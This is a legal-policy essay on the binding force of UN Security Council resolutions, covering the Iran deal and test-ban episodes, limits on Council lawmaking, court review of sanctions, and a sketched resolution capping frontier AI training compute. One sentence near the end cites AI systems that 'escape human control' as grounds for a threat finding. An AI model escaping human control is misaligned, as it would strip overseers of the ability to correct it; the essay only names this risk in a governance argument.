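The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the Iran nuclear deal without making all of it legally binding, and used different verbs for different parts. Resolutions 1696 to 1929, which had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, were to end once the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps, which it did on 16 January 2016.

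| Paragraph | Subject | Key words | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deal itself | "Endorses", "urges" | No |
| 2 | Support for the deal from all states | "Calls upon"; "as may be appropriate" | Disputed, probably not |
| 7(a) | End of the earlier resolutions | "Decides", under Article 41 | Yes |
| 7(b), most of it | Limits on nuclear, missile and arms trade with Iran; asset freezes and travel bans | "Shall comply" | Yes |
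| 7(b), the rest | Iran's ballistic missile work; cargo inspections | "Called upon to comply" | Probably not |
| 8 | End of the whole resolution, ten years after the deal's formal adoption | "Decides" | Yes |
| 11 and 12 | Return of the earlier sanctions if the deal fails | "Decides" | Yes |

#### Did the vote pre-empt Congress?

Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Ben Cardin, its senior Democrat, had asked Obama to postpone the Council vote until Congress finished its review. Secretary of State John Kerry replied that the other governments were entitled to vote when they chose and had agreed to delay the vote's effects out of respect for Congress.

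The timetable partly supports Kerry's argument. The deal did not formally take effect until 18 October, a month after the review period ended, and Congress could have blocked the American part of it before then. The Senate's September vote to move ahead with a resolution of disapproval was 58 to 42, two votes short of the 60 needed.

But the senators' complaint had substance. The Council's decision to end the UN sanctions was binding and did not depend on Congress. If Congress had rejected the deal, the United States would have kept its own sanctions while other countries' duty to isolate Iran lapsed. Congress was still legally free to reject the deal, but the Council's decision made the consequences of doing so much worse.

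The president's powers at home came from Congress in any case. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, pointed out in a 2016 article that Obama carried out the deal with authority that earlier Congresses had delegated, including the power to waive sanctions. His article appears in the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution* (2017).

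#### The withdrawal in 2018

President Obama had relied on waivers to lift sanctions on Iran, and he could not stop a successor from refusing to renew the waivers. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal and would restore its sanctions, and no vote in Congress or the Security Council prevented him from doing so.

Iran said that the withdrawal violated resolution 2231. Its best argument was paragraph 2, in which the Council called on all states to support the deal and to refrain from undermining it. "Calls upon" can create a duty under the Namibia test, and the resolution's preamble recalls Article 25. But the Council asked states to take only such action "as may be appropriate", and it wrote "shall comply" where it meant to bind them. The better view is that the United States abandoned a political promise that the Council had endorsed,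 without breaching a binding decision. Many governments still condemned the withdrawal.

Leaving the Iran nuclear deal did weaken the United States' position in the Council. In August 2020 it tried to trigger the return of UN sanctions, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant in the deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected, and the Council took no action. Russia's foreign minister quoted the Namibia opinion, in which the International Court of Justice said that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them.

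#### The sanctions dispute since 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was not performing its commitments, which started the "snapback" procedure.

After such a notification, the old sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member can therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it. A Russian and Chinese attempt to postpone the deadline failed a week later, with nine members against. RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia's representative told the Council any revived resolutions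 were "null and void".

Since then governments have disagreed about whether the sanctions are in force. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) sets out the two dates involved. The three European states say the earlier sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China say the notification was void and resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending UN sanctions on Iran for good.

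China's representative at the General Assembly gave the main objections in October 2026. He blamed the American withdrawal and American military action during negotiations. He also said the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedures before going to the Council.

The text favours the Europeans on procedure. Paragraph 11 requires only that a participant "believes" there has been significant non-performance, and elsewhere the Council merely encouraged the parties to settle disputes through the deal's procedures. The objection about the Europeans' conduct is harder to dismiss because it applies the principle from the Namibia opinion. But that objection was stronger against the United States in 2020, since the United States had left the deal and the Europeans never did.

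The Council's later practice also gives some support to the European view, and under the Kosovo opinion such practice can help to interpret a resolution. On 12 March 2026, two weeks into the American war on Iran, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Council overruled them by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, in a procedural vote that neither could veto.

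Russia and China could still block the monitoring, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to renew the mandate of the panel of experts that investigates breaches, although 11 members voted for it. The sanctions committee had no chair that month, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The British government still maintains, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, that the sanctions are "binding on every Member State". On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that the United States would seek an independent multilateral panel to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

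### The test ban and resolution 2310

The Iran deal never came before the Senate as a treaty, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did. President Clinton signed it in September 1996. On 13 October 1999, 51 senators voted against it, so it failed to win even a simple majority. The United States is now one of nine states whose missing ratifications keep the treaty out of force. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023.

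In August 2016, American newspapers reported that Obama wanted a Council resolution against nuclear testing for the treaty's twentieth anniversary. One account suggested that the resolution would ban testing outright, and another described it as a call on states not to test. The State Department told Corker that the plan also included a statement by the five permanent members that a nuclear test would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty.

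Those words come from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which imposes a duty on signatories until they make clear that they will not join. Corker wrote to Obama on 12 August that endorsing the phrase would in effect submit the United States to a treaty that the Senate had rejected. His committee held a hearing on 7 September. He said that the agreement "could be about apple pie" and that the hearing was not about the merits of a test ban.

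#### The senators' case

Rademaker (2016), a former assistant secretary of state who had handled arms control under George W. Bush, gave the fullest statement of the objection in *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution*. He accepted that many scholars would think the Council could ban nuclear tests under Chapter VII, on the ground that the Senate had consented in advance when it approved the Charter in 1945. He answered that this reasoning would turn the Council into a "global super-legislature", able to act on any subject it could connect with peace.

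He told the senators to watch for the phrase "Acting under Chapter VII" and for paragraphs beginning with "Decides". He also warned that the Council often starts with a mild resolution and builds up to a strong one.

Rademaker also saw the statement on "object and purpose" as a threat. The Senate has never approved the Vienna Convention, partly because many senators do not accept that a president's signature alone can bind the country. In 2008 Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, wrote that the 1996 signature created no legal obligations for the United States. Rademaker found it hard to see how such a duty could begin and end with each president's opinion of the treaty.

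Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, gave the committee the opposite view. He said the idea that a state may freely violate a treaty it has just signed was a "radical new legal theory." He also said the treaty was still on the Senate's calendar, and senators could go on ignoring or rejecting it.

Goldsmith's article was less favorable to the committee. Congress had given the president an unqualified power to vote in the Council, he wrote, so senators were complaining about authority that Congress itself had granted. He thought there might be some constitutional limit on agreeing to a resolution that imposed "large and novel" obligations, but said that this was untested and that the president would have the stronger arguments.

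On 8 September, 33 Republican senators warned Obama that if he accepted obligations the Senate had rejected, they would try to cut off funds to the body that runs the treaty's monitoring stations. The United States was paying about $32 million a year, nearly a quarter of that body's budget. The stations detected a North Korean nuclear test on 9 September. Republicans in both houses then introduced bills to end the funding if the Council adopted a binding text.

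#### Why the resolution created no duties

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2310 (2016)* on 23 September 2016 by 14 votes to none, with Egypt abstaining. The resolution urges the remaining states to sign and ratify the treaty. In paragraph 4, it calls upon all states to refrain from nuclear tests and to keep their existing moratoria. It merely notes the permanent members' statement on "object and purpose", and the Council decided only to remain seized of the matter.

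Paragraph 4 does not appear to bind states, although its opening is very close to the wording in which the International Court of Justice found a binding duty concerning Namibia, and the preamble describes the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to international peace and security. The paragraph stresses that moratoria lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" that the treaty would have, and the Council cited neither Chapter VII nor Article 25. The discussions that led to the resolution, which the Namibia test also takes into account, support the same reading. Kerry had promised Corker in writing, on the day of the hearing, that the United States would not support a binding prohibition.

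Corker credited the Senate, saying in *Corker Responds To Obama Administration* that the administration had "changed course" after the warnings at the hearing. There is little evidence of a change. In early August a White House spokesman was already describing a text that would "call on states not to test", and Goldsmith doubted from the start that Obama would seek a ban. The senators probably influenced the explicit disclaimer in paragraph 4, and they certainly got the administration to rule out Chapter VII in writing. Afterwards Corker and two other critics of the plan, Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio, acknowledged that the resolution created no new legal prohibition.

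### How far a president can go round the Senate

The Council did not impose on the United States a duty that the Senate had refused in either case. The binding parts of resolution 2231 restricted trade with Iran and other foreign dealings, which Congress had long let presidents control. Obama's promise to Iran of relief from American sanctions remained a political commitment, and his successor dropped it in an afternoon. Before the vote on the test ban resolution, the administration disclaimed any binding effect in writing. The two episodes show that a president can use the Council to put political weight behind a policy that Congress dislikes, but they are poor evidence that a president can bind the country to a treaty the Senate has voted down.

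If the Council had banned nuclear tests under Chapter VII with American support, Article 25 would have bound the United States, provided that the Council had the power to make such a rule. The opponents' strongest objection was that the ban would have been harder to leave than the test-ban treaty the Senate had rejected. A party to the treaty can withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at risk, but a Council ban would have ended only through a new vote, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

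Another complaint, which Goldsmith quoted, was that the plan would let Russia and China bind the United States without the scrutiny of Congress. The United States could veto any such resolution, so senators should worry about a president who chooses not to.

Even if resolution 2310 had forbidden nuclear testing, Congress could have funded or ordered a test, just as it reopened the chrome trade in 1971, and American courts would have followed the statute. It would have been up to other governments to respond to the breach. Because the resolution does not forbid testing, a president who wants to test does not need such a statute to override the Council. Trump did not need one when he announced in October 2025 that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

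## Legal limits on the Council, and who can enforce them

An act of Congress can let American companies ignore a Council resolution, but it does not release the United States from its duty to other states. A government that wants to escape that duty has to argue that the Council exceeded its powers. Because Article 25 ends with the words "in accordance with the present Charter", even lawyers who accept that the Council may make general rules look to the Charter for limits on those rules. The limits are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to find anyone with the authority to enforce them.

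### Purposes, principles and domestic jurisdiction

Under Article 24(2), the Council "shall act in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations". Articles 1 and 2 list these, including keeping the peace, the self-determination of peoples, respect for human rights and the equality of states. *In the Name of International Peace and Security* (Velásquez-Ruiz, 2011) reports that the German international lawyer Bruno Simma regards the list as directly applicable law, not just political guidance.

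The Charter's list of purposes is too broad to rule out much. Keeping the peace is the first purpose, so the Council can nearly always cite it. Velásquez-Ruiz quotes the American scholar José Alvarez, who thought a dominant power acting through the Council "can do almost anything" and still seem to respect the Charter's vague purposes.

Delegates at San Francisco also rejected a stricter text. Article 1(1) requires the United Nations to settle disputes "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law", but those words do not cover collective measures against threats to the peace. Some delegations wanted to extend them to such measures. The Spanish international lawyer Hinojosa Martínez, writing in 2008, infers from the debates that the others refused because a state could then have contested a binding decision during a crisis by alleging a breach of international law. A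 Council measure is therefore not unlawful merely because it departs from ordinary international law. The objecting state must show that the measure conflicts with the Charter or with a rule that nobody may set aside.

A state that objects to a general rule might invoke Article 2(7), which protects matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but that article does not limit enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Hinojosa Martínez concludes that the Council may not use its powers under other chapters to intervene in domestic matters. On his reading, resolution 1540 would have been easier to challenge if it had rested on Article 25 alone, as some governments wanted.

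What counts as domestic is also uncertain. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the present Court, called this an "essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. States that have made treaties on a subject have difficulty claiming that it is purely internal, and many had made treaties on terrorism before 2001. A state's argument under Article 2(7) is strongest when the Council is not using its Chapter VII powers and the subject has little history of international regulation.

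### Jus cogens and human rights

Few lawyers now deny that jus cogens limits the Council. The classic statement came from Elihu Lauterpacht, a British lawyer whom Bosnia had appointed as a judge in its genocide case against Yugoslavia. Bosnia argued that the Council's September 1991 embargo on arms sales to the whole of Yugoslavia left it unable to defend its people. Lauterpacht wrote in 1993 that Article 103 could not give a Council resolution priority over jus cogens. He said one had only to imagine a resolution requiring states to take part in genocide for "its unacceptability to be apparent". Hinojosa Martínez agrees, reasoning that the Charter's drafters cannot have wanted the Council to be able to set aside the foundations of the legal order that gives it its powers.

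In 2022 the International Law Commission concluded that an otherwise binding act of an international organisation creates no obligation if it conflicts with jus cogens.

But states have never agreed on a full list of these rules. In her 2004 book *The Chapter VII Powers of the United Nations Security Council*, Erika de Wet names the bans on genocide, slavery, racial discrimination and the unilateral use of force, the basic rules of humanitarian law, and the rights to self-defence and self-determination. Even this list would rarely affect a resolution that ordered states to license an activity, freeze funds or file reports. Lauterpacht's opinion also did not end the embargo on Bosnia. The other judges did not rule on whether the embargo was lawful, and the Council began to lift it only in November 1995, when the war was ending.

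Human rights would restrict the Council more often, because freezing assets, banning travel and creating new crimes all affect them. Promoting respect for human rights is one of the purposes in Article 1, so the Council has to take account of it. However, the detailed rules are in treaties that the United Nations has not joined, and Article 103 ranks those treaties below a Council decision. *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* (Wood and Sthoeger, 2022) adds that nobody has settled how far customary human rights law applies to international organisations.

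De Wet avoids part of this problem by staying within the Charter. According to Velásquez-Ruiz, she argues that the Council must balance its primary goal, peace, against the Charter's secondary goals. Her approach gives human rights some weight in every decision but does not specify how much.

Human rights have had more effect as a guide to interpreting resolutions. In 2007 the House of Lords upheld the detention of Hilal Al-Jedda by British forces in Iraq, but in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain. The court presumed that the Council does not intend to make states breach fundamental human rights unless it uses clear and explicit language, and it found no such language.

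### Necessity and proportionality

In *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian translation of his 2005 article on the Council as a legislator, Talmon derives a principle of proportionality from the Charter. Several articles on the Council's powers, including 40, 42 and 51, refer to measures that are "necessary" or that the Council "deems necessary". He concludes that the Council may make general rules only when treaties and custom cannot deal with the danger in time, so such rules are always emergency legislation.

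The Council's general rules rest on Article 41, which does not contain the word "necessary". Talmon is probably right to extend the necessity requirement to that article, since it would be odd if the Council needed a stronger reason to order a blockade than to order a permanent change in every country's criminal law. But he concedes that the requirement restrains the Council very little in practice. The Council judges for itself what is necessary, and in his view it breaches the Charter only when the burden on members is manifestly out of proportion to the aim.

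Lawyers also differ about when the ordinary methods have failed. Talmon thinks a gap in existing law can justify a resolution, and so can a treaty that is far from entering into force, as the financing convention was in 2001. Velásquez-Ruiz replies that states already have procedures for filling gaps. He believes the Charter gives the Council no power to legislate, but since it has legislated anyway, he wants it to consult states before finding a threat to the peace and before imposing duties.

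### Rewriting treaties and regulating weapons

In 2002 and 2003, many governments objected to the resolutions that shielded certain peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court, arguing that the Council could not amend a treaty. Pakistan and South Africa denied in general terms that the Council could change agreements that sovereign states had freely negotiated.

The objection is persuasive if it means that the Council cannot alter a treaty's text, but a binding decision can override the treaty without altering it. In resolution 748, the UN Security Council (1992) called on all states to apply the sanctions on Libya "notwithstanding the existence of any rights or obligations" under any international agreement, contract or licence. Talmon accepts that a general rule without an end date can have the practical effect of modifying a treaty. He thinks the real question is whether the Council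 had the power to impose the duty.

He does argue that the Council cannot force states to join a treaty or impose a whole one on them, because treaties contain technical and administrative clauses that are unnecessary for removing a threat to the peace. The American delegate gave a similar assurance in the 2004 debate on resolution 1540, saying that states outside a treaty "will not be forced, through this draft resolution, to adopt" it. But this limit depends on what is necessary. If a ban works only with inspectors and a budget, the same reasoning would let the Council impose those too. In 2007 the Council put almost all of the unratified agreement on the Lebanon tribunal into effect, including the clause on sharing costs.

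The most specific limit concerns weapons. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans "to be submitted to the Members" for regulating armaments. Talmon takes this to mean that members must be free to refuse the plans, so in his view the Council cannot ban a type of weapon for every state, cap military budgets or make states report their arms purchases. It also cannot cancel the right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It can still disarm a particular state whose conduct makes its weapons a threat, as it did with Iraq.

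Hinojosa Martínez notes that Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, thought the Council could make its Article 26 plans for regulating armaments binding by declaring that failure to follow them threatened the peace. Hinojosa Martínez rejects this because it would bypass states' right to refuse the plans, but he also rejects the claim that Article 26 rules out general legislation on other subjects. His reading seems the soundest. If Kelsen were right, the words "to be submitted to the Members" would have no effect. Article 26 mentions only armaments, so it is weak evidence of limits on legislation about money or travel, for example. Resolution 1540 stays within the Article 26 limit because it deals with private groups and leaves states' own arsenals alone.

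### A general duty with no end date

Talmon adds two conditions. The first is that the duty must have a genuine link to peace. The Council could find that one country's excessive claim to coastal waters threatened the peace, but it could not fix the width of territorial waters for all states. It could regulate payments connected with terrorism or the spread of weapons, but not financial transactions in general.

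The second limit is that every UN member that wants to speak must get a hearing before the Council votes. Article 31 lets the Council judge whose interests a matter specially affects, and one objection is that a rule covering all states equally specially affects none of them. Talmon replies that a state's interest does not shrink because others share it, and that the Council has no discretion to refuse a hearing when it legislates. Hinojosa Martínez thinks it would be hard to base this requirement on Article 31 but considers a hearing politically essential. Resolution 1373 would not meet the requirement, whether legal or political. According to Hinojosa Martínez, the United States showed its proposal to the other permanent members on 26 September 2001, and the Council adopted it two days later in a five-minute meeting.

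Neither condition sets a time limit, and Talmon does not think emergency legislation has to be temporary. In principle a resolution lasts until the Council achieves its purpose, but he saw no end in sight to the fight against terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He also points out that if states later negotiate a treaty on the same subject, Article 103 gives the resolution priority wherever the two conflict. The Council would then have to repeal the resolution or approve the treaty, so any permanent member could obstruct a treaty that the rest of the world preferred.

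Hinojosa Martínez would probably not object to a missing end date alone, since he expected resolution 1373 to produce results only in the medium and long term. He is more concerned about whether states agree with the rule. When the Council described terrorism in resolution 1566, the governments negotiating a general convention on terrorism treated its wording as irrelevant. He also quotes the German scholar Christian Tomuschat, who found it less convincing to trace a duty back to ratification once ratification "disappears in the shadows of the past". This is a strong objection to an open-ended duty, because over time fewer people in government will have had any part in accepting it.

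A duty that does much for peace when the Council imposes it may do little 20 years later but still harm privacy or property. Under De Wet's balancing test, the Council would then have to weigh the benefit against the harm again, and a review date would make it do so. Without one, any permanent member can veto a change to the duty.

### What the International Court has said

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion after several members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo or the Middle East. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court held, by nine votes to five, that these costs were expenses of the organisation, which its members must share.

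The judges observed that national legal systems often have a procedure for testing whether an official act is valid, but that the United Nations has none. Delegates at San Francisco had rejected proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret the Charter. Each UN body must therefore decide on its own powers, "in the first place at least". The same opinion is the source of the presumption of lawfulness, which helps those who defend the Council's general rules.

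A presumption can be rebutted, and the phrase "in the first place" implies that others may disagree later. Hinojosa Martínez cites a San Francisco committee report under which a UN body's interpretation of the Charter "will be without binding force" if it is not "generally acceptable". The report gave no method for deciding what is generally acceptable. Bohdan Winiarski, the Court's president, proposed an answer in his 1962 dissent, arguing that in exceptional cases a state may have to decide for itself to reject an invalid act.

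In the Namibia opinion of 1971, the Court said that it had no power of judicial review over other UN bodies. It still examined the objections to the resolutions, because it had to in order to answer the question. Talmon points out that the Court later referred to South Africa's presence as "validly declared illegal", which suggests that it had at least implicitly reviewed the Council's decisions.

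The issue came up more directly in the Lockerbie order of 1992, where the majority held only *prima facie* that Libya had to obey resolution 748. Franck interprets the order as a soft claim to a power of review. He argues that the judges could have declared they would never question a Chapter VII decision, but instead seem to have found that Libya had not yet shown that the Council acted in bad faith or exceeded its powers. The words *prima facie* support his reading, since a court with no power to consider validity would have little reason to leave the question open. But the order was very short, and an urgent hearing was a poor occasion to settle the point.

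The individual opinions show how divided the judges were:

- Manfred Lachs of Poland, who voted with the majority, called the Court "the guardian of legality for the international community as a whole".
- Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana, also in the majority, asked whether the Council's power to characterise a situation had any limits and, if so, which body could declare them. He did not answer.
- Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka dissented in Libya's favour, but he considered a finding under Article 39 to be "entirely within the discretion of the Council".
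- Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria also dissented. In Bedjaoui's *Dissenting Opinion*, he described a well-defined legal dispute over whether Libya had to hand over its nationals, which the Court was there to decide.

In 1998 the Court ruled that it could hear Libya's case. Its American president, Stephen Schwebel, dissented, arguing that the Charter gave the Court no power to review the Council. The parties ended the case in 2003, before a final judgment.

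The International Court of Justice would seldom have the opportunity to review the Council's actions, even if it were willing. Only states can be parties to its cases, so nobody can sue the Council there. It could consider a resolution's validity only if one state relied on the resolution against another, or if a UN body asked for a non-binding advisory opinion.

### Courts that refuse to apply a resolution

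No court can strike down a Council resolution worldwide. A national or regional court can only annul the local law that carries out the resolution, as British judges did in the Ahmed case, and the international duty to comply remains. Europe's courts argued over this approach for eight years in the case of Yassin Kadi.

In October 2001 the Council's committee on Al-Qaida and the Taliban listed Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in the European Union. The EU froze his assets under a regulation that copied the list. Nobody told him what the evidence was, and no court had heard him.

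The EU's Court of First Instance rejected his challenge in 2005. It reasoned that reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the resolution behind it, which European law did not permit. It made one exception, for jus cogens. The judges said that a resolution that breached those rules would bind neither UN members nor the EU, but they found no breach in his case.

The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It held that it had to review every EU act fully against fundamental rights, including acts that carried out Council resolutions. It said it was reviewing only the EU regulation, and that annulling it would not challenge the resolution's priority in international law. The Court annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets because he had received neither the evidence against him nor a hearing, but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct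 these faults.

The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the Council's committee, sent it to Kadi and froze his assets again. A lower EU court annulled the new freeze in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals. It required EU authorities to support at least one specific allegation with evidence, and they had supported none. The committee had already taken him off its list in October 2012. The freeze had stayed in force during the appeals, so the EU never released his money while the Council still listed him.

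The 2008 *Kadi* judgment thus did not put Europe in open breach, but it probably influenced the Council more than any ruling about the Charter. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the Al-Qaida list. *UNSC and the Rule of Law*, a report from the Institute for International Law and Justice at New York University, had treated lawsuits like Kadi's as a challenge to the Council's authority and advised the Council to review its listings periodically without waiting for pressure from courts.

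The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar question in *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland*. In resolution 1483 of May 2003, the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior members of Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. Its committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom it described as head of finance for the Iraqi secret services, and a company he managed. Swiss courts checked that the names were on the list but refused to examine whether they belonged there.

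In June 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland by 15 votes to 2. Because resolution 1483 did not expressly stop national courts from reviewing a confiscation, the court applied the presumption it had used in Al-Jedda and held that the Swiss courts should have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary. On this interpretation, Switzerland could have both obeyed the Council and respected the right to a fair hearing, so the question of Article 103 did not arise.

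The German judge, Angelika Nußberger, dissented because she thought the majority had interpreted away a real conflict. Her criticism has force, because a Swiss court that found a listing arbitrary would have had to block a transfer that the Council had ordered without making an exception for arbitrary listings. The majority's method also works only when the Council has not said whether national courts may review how a resolution is applied. If a future resolution expressly forbade such review, the judges would have to choose between the two duties.

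### States that refuse to comply

Courts usually reach these questions when a person or company brings a complaint, but a government can also decide for itself that the Council has broken the law. Antonios Tzanakopoulos, a Greek international lawyer, gives the fullest defence of this in *Disobeying the Security Council* (2011). He argues that the United Nations is legally responsible when the Council imposes sanctions that violate the Charter or other binding rules. No court can settle the matter, so states have to judge it for themselves. A state may then refuse to obey as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act meant to make a wrongdoer stop. He treats judgments like Kadi's as part of the same process, since a court is an organ of the state.

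The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations support the first step of Tzanakopoulos's argument because, as Wood and Sthoeger note, they attribute a body's conduct to its organisation even when the body exceeds its authority. They give less support to his remedy. A member may take countermeasures against its own organisation only if these are consistent with the organisation's rules, which for the UN include Article 25 of the Charter. His theory also lets each state judge its own case, and North Korea and Iran have both called resolutions against them unlawful. He requires that disobedience aim to make the Council comply with the law, which would exclude a state that simply wants to keep its weapons, but someone still has to determine the state's aim.

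Collective refusal is more credible than refusal by a single state. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity, which then had 53 members, said its members would stop applying the flight ban on Libya from September unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country. Its leaders argued that the sanctions resolutions violated the Charter and had caused great hardship. In August the two governments accepted a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and the Council approved the plan within days. They also faced other pressures, including the victims' families' wish for a trial. But more than a quarter of the UN's members had threatened to stop complying, and punishing all of them would have been impractical.

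Wood and Sthoeger have no doubt that resolutions 1373 and 1540 were lawful, but they warn that if the Council seems to be acting routinely as a "world legislator" without good reason, states "may simply cease to comply with its demands, whatever their legal obligations".

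## What a binding resolution on frontier AI would have to contain

A rule on frontier AI would apply to some of the world's most valuable companies, and perhaps to governments, so its wording would face much closer scrutiny than the Council's rules on terrorists and arms smugglers did. Its drafters would first have to decide what to limit, and proposed AI treaties are the best source for that.

### What the rule would limit

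Developers create a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is a limit on that total. The measure is crude, but a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

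AI chips are easier to control than most goods. Nvidia designs the great majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, which makes it hard to hide.

Release is harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them, so a rule has to apply before publication.

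### The published drafts

The most detailed proposal is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. It sets these limits:

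- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) are banned.
- Further training of an existing model is banned above 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

These limits are strict. According to the draft, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk only for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

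To check compliance, Scher and colleagues would have every state find all its chip clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to move these clusters to declared sites and would update the register of clusters every 90 days. Inspectors would continuously monitor the declared sites and chip factories. A state would have to open a suspected secret site to inspectors within 24 hours if the United States and China both agreed to the inspection.

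The number 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to perform a given amount of computation. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours.

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a shorter text with the same upper limit.

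| Subject | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervision | From 10²¹ FLOP, by national regulators | From 10²² FLOP, by international inspectors |
| Governments' own programmes | Covered, civilian and military | Covered |
| Release | Bans deployment, transfer and possession above the limit | No general rule; limits further training of published models |
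| How states consent | Ratification | No clause on ratification |
| Leaving | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and giving up or disabling large chip clusters |
| Role of the Security Council | Receives reports of suspected dangerous development | A body to appeal to before using force |

Neither draft uses the Security Council to create duties. Miotti's draft would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so a few states could not block it by refusing to ratify, as they have with the nuclear test-ban treaty. But two countries with no large data centres could bring it into force between them.

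The 2025 draft leaves open how states would join. Once they had, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could amend the agreement by consensus, and the amendment would take effect for every party. A state that joined would therefore be accepting future rules in advance, much as UN members do under Article 25 of the UN Charter, but with two governments initially deciding instead of the Security Council's fifteen. Unlike a UN member facing a Security Council decision, it could withdraw.

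The draft also lets parties take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on data centres, even in countries that never joined. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which is a weak basis. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack, even on the wider readings that allow a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. A treaty also cannot authorise force against a state outside it. Only the Council could do that, under Article 42, so this clause needs the Council's approval most.

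### An illustrative resolution

The following text illustrates how such a resolution might work. It is not a draft from any government or organisation.

The resolution would determine that training the most capable AI models without effective safeguards is a threat to international peace and security, because it could produce systems that escape human control or help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. Acting under Article 41 of Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council would then decide that all states must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any person or company under their jurisdiction from training an AI model above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, or releasing its weights, without a licence that meets minimum standards. States would also have to require owners of AI chip clusters above a set size to declare them. An annex would set the compute threshold, licensing standards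 and cluster size, and a committee of all Council members could amend it by consensus. States would have to report to the committee within 120 days and every year thereafter. All these measures would lapse after three years unless the Council extended them.

### Does frontier AI threaten the peace?

Nothing in Article 39 excludes AI, and the Council has already treated general dangers such as terrorism as threats to the peace. If nine members voted to find that frontier AI is such a threat and no permanent member vetoed the finding, a court would be very unlikely to reject it, because the judges in Tadić recognised that the Council has wide discretion. The difficult part is defining the threat and connecting it to the rule the resolution imposes.

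The Council could more easily base a resolution on the danger of weapons, because it already treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat. It would need to go only one step further to find that unprotected AI models make those weapons easier to build. Governments have linked AI to such weapons since the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, when the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that AI could aid their pursuit "by state and non-state actors alike", according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023).

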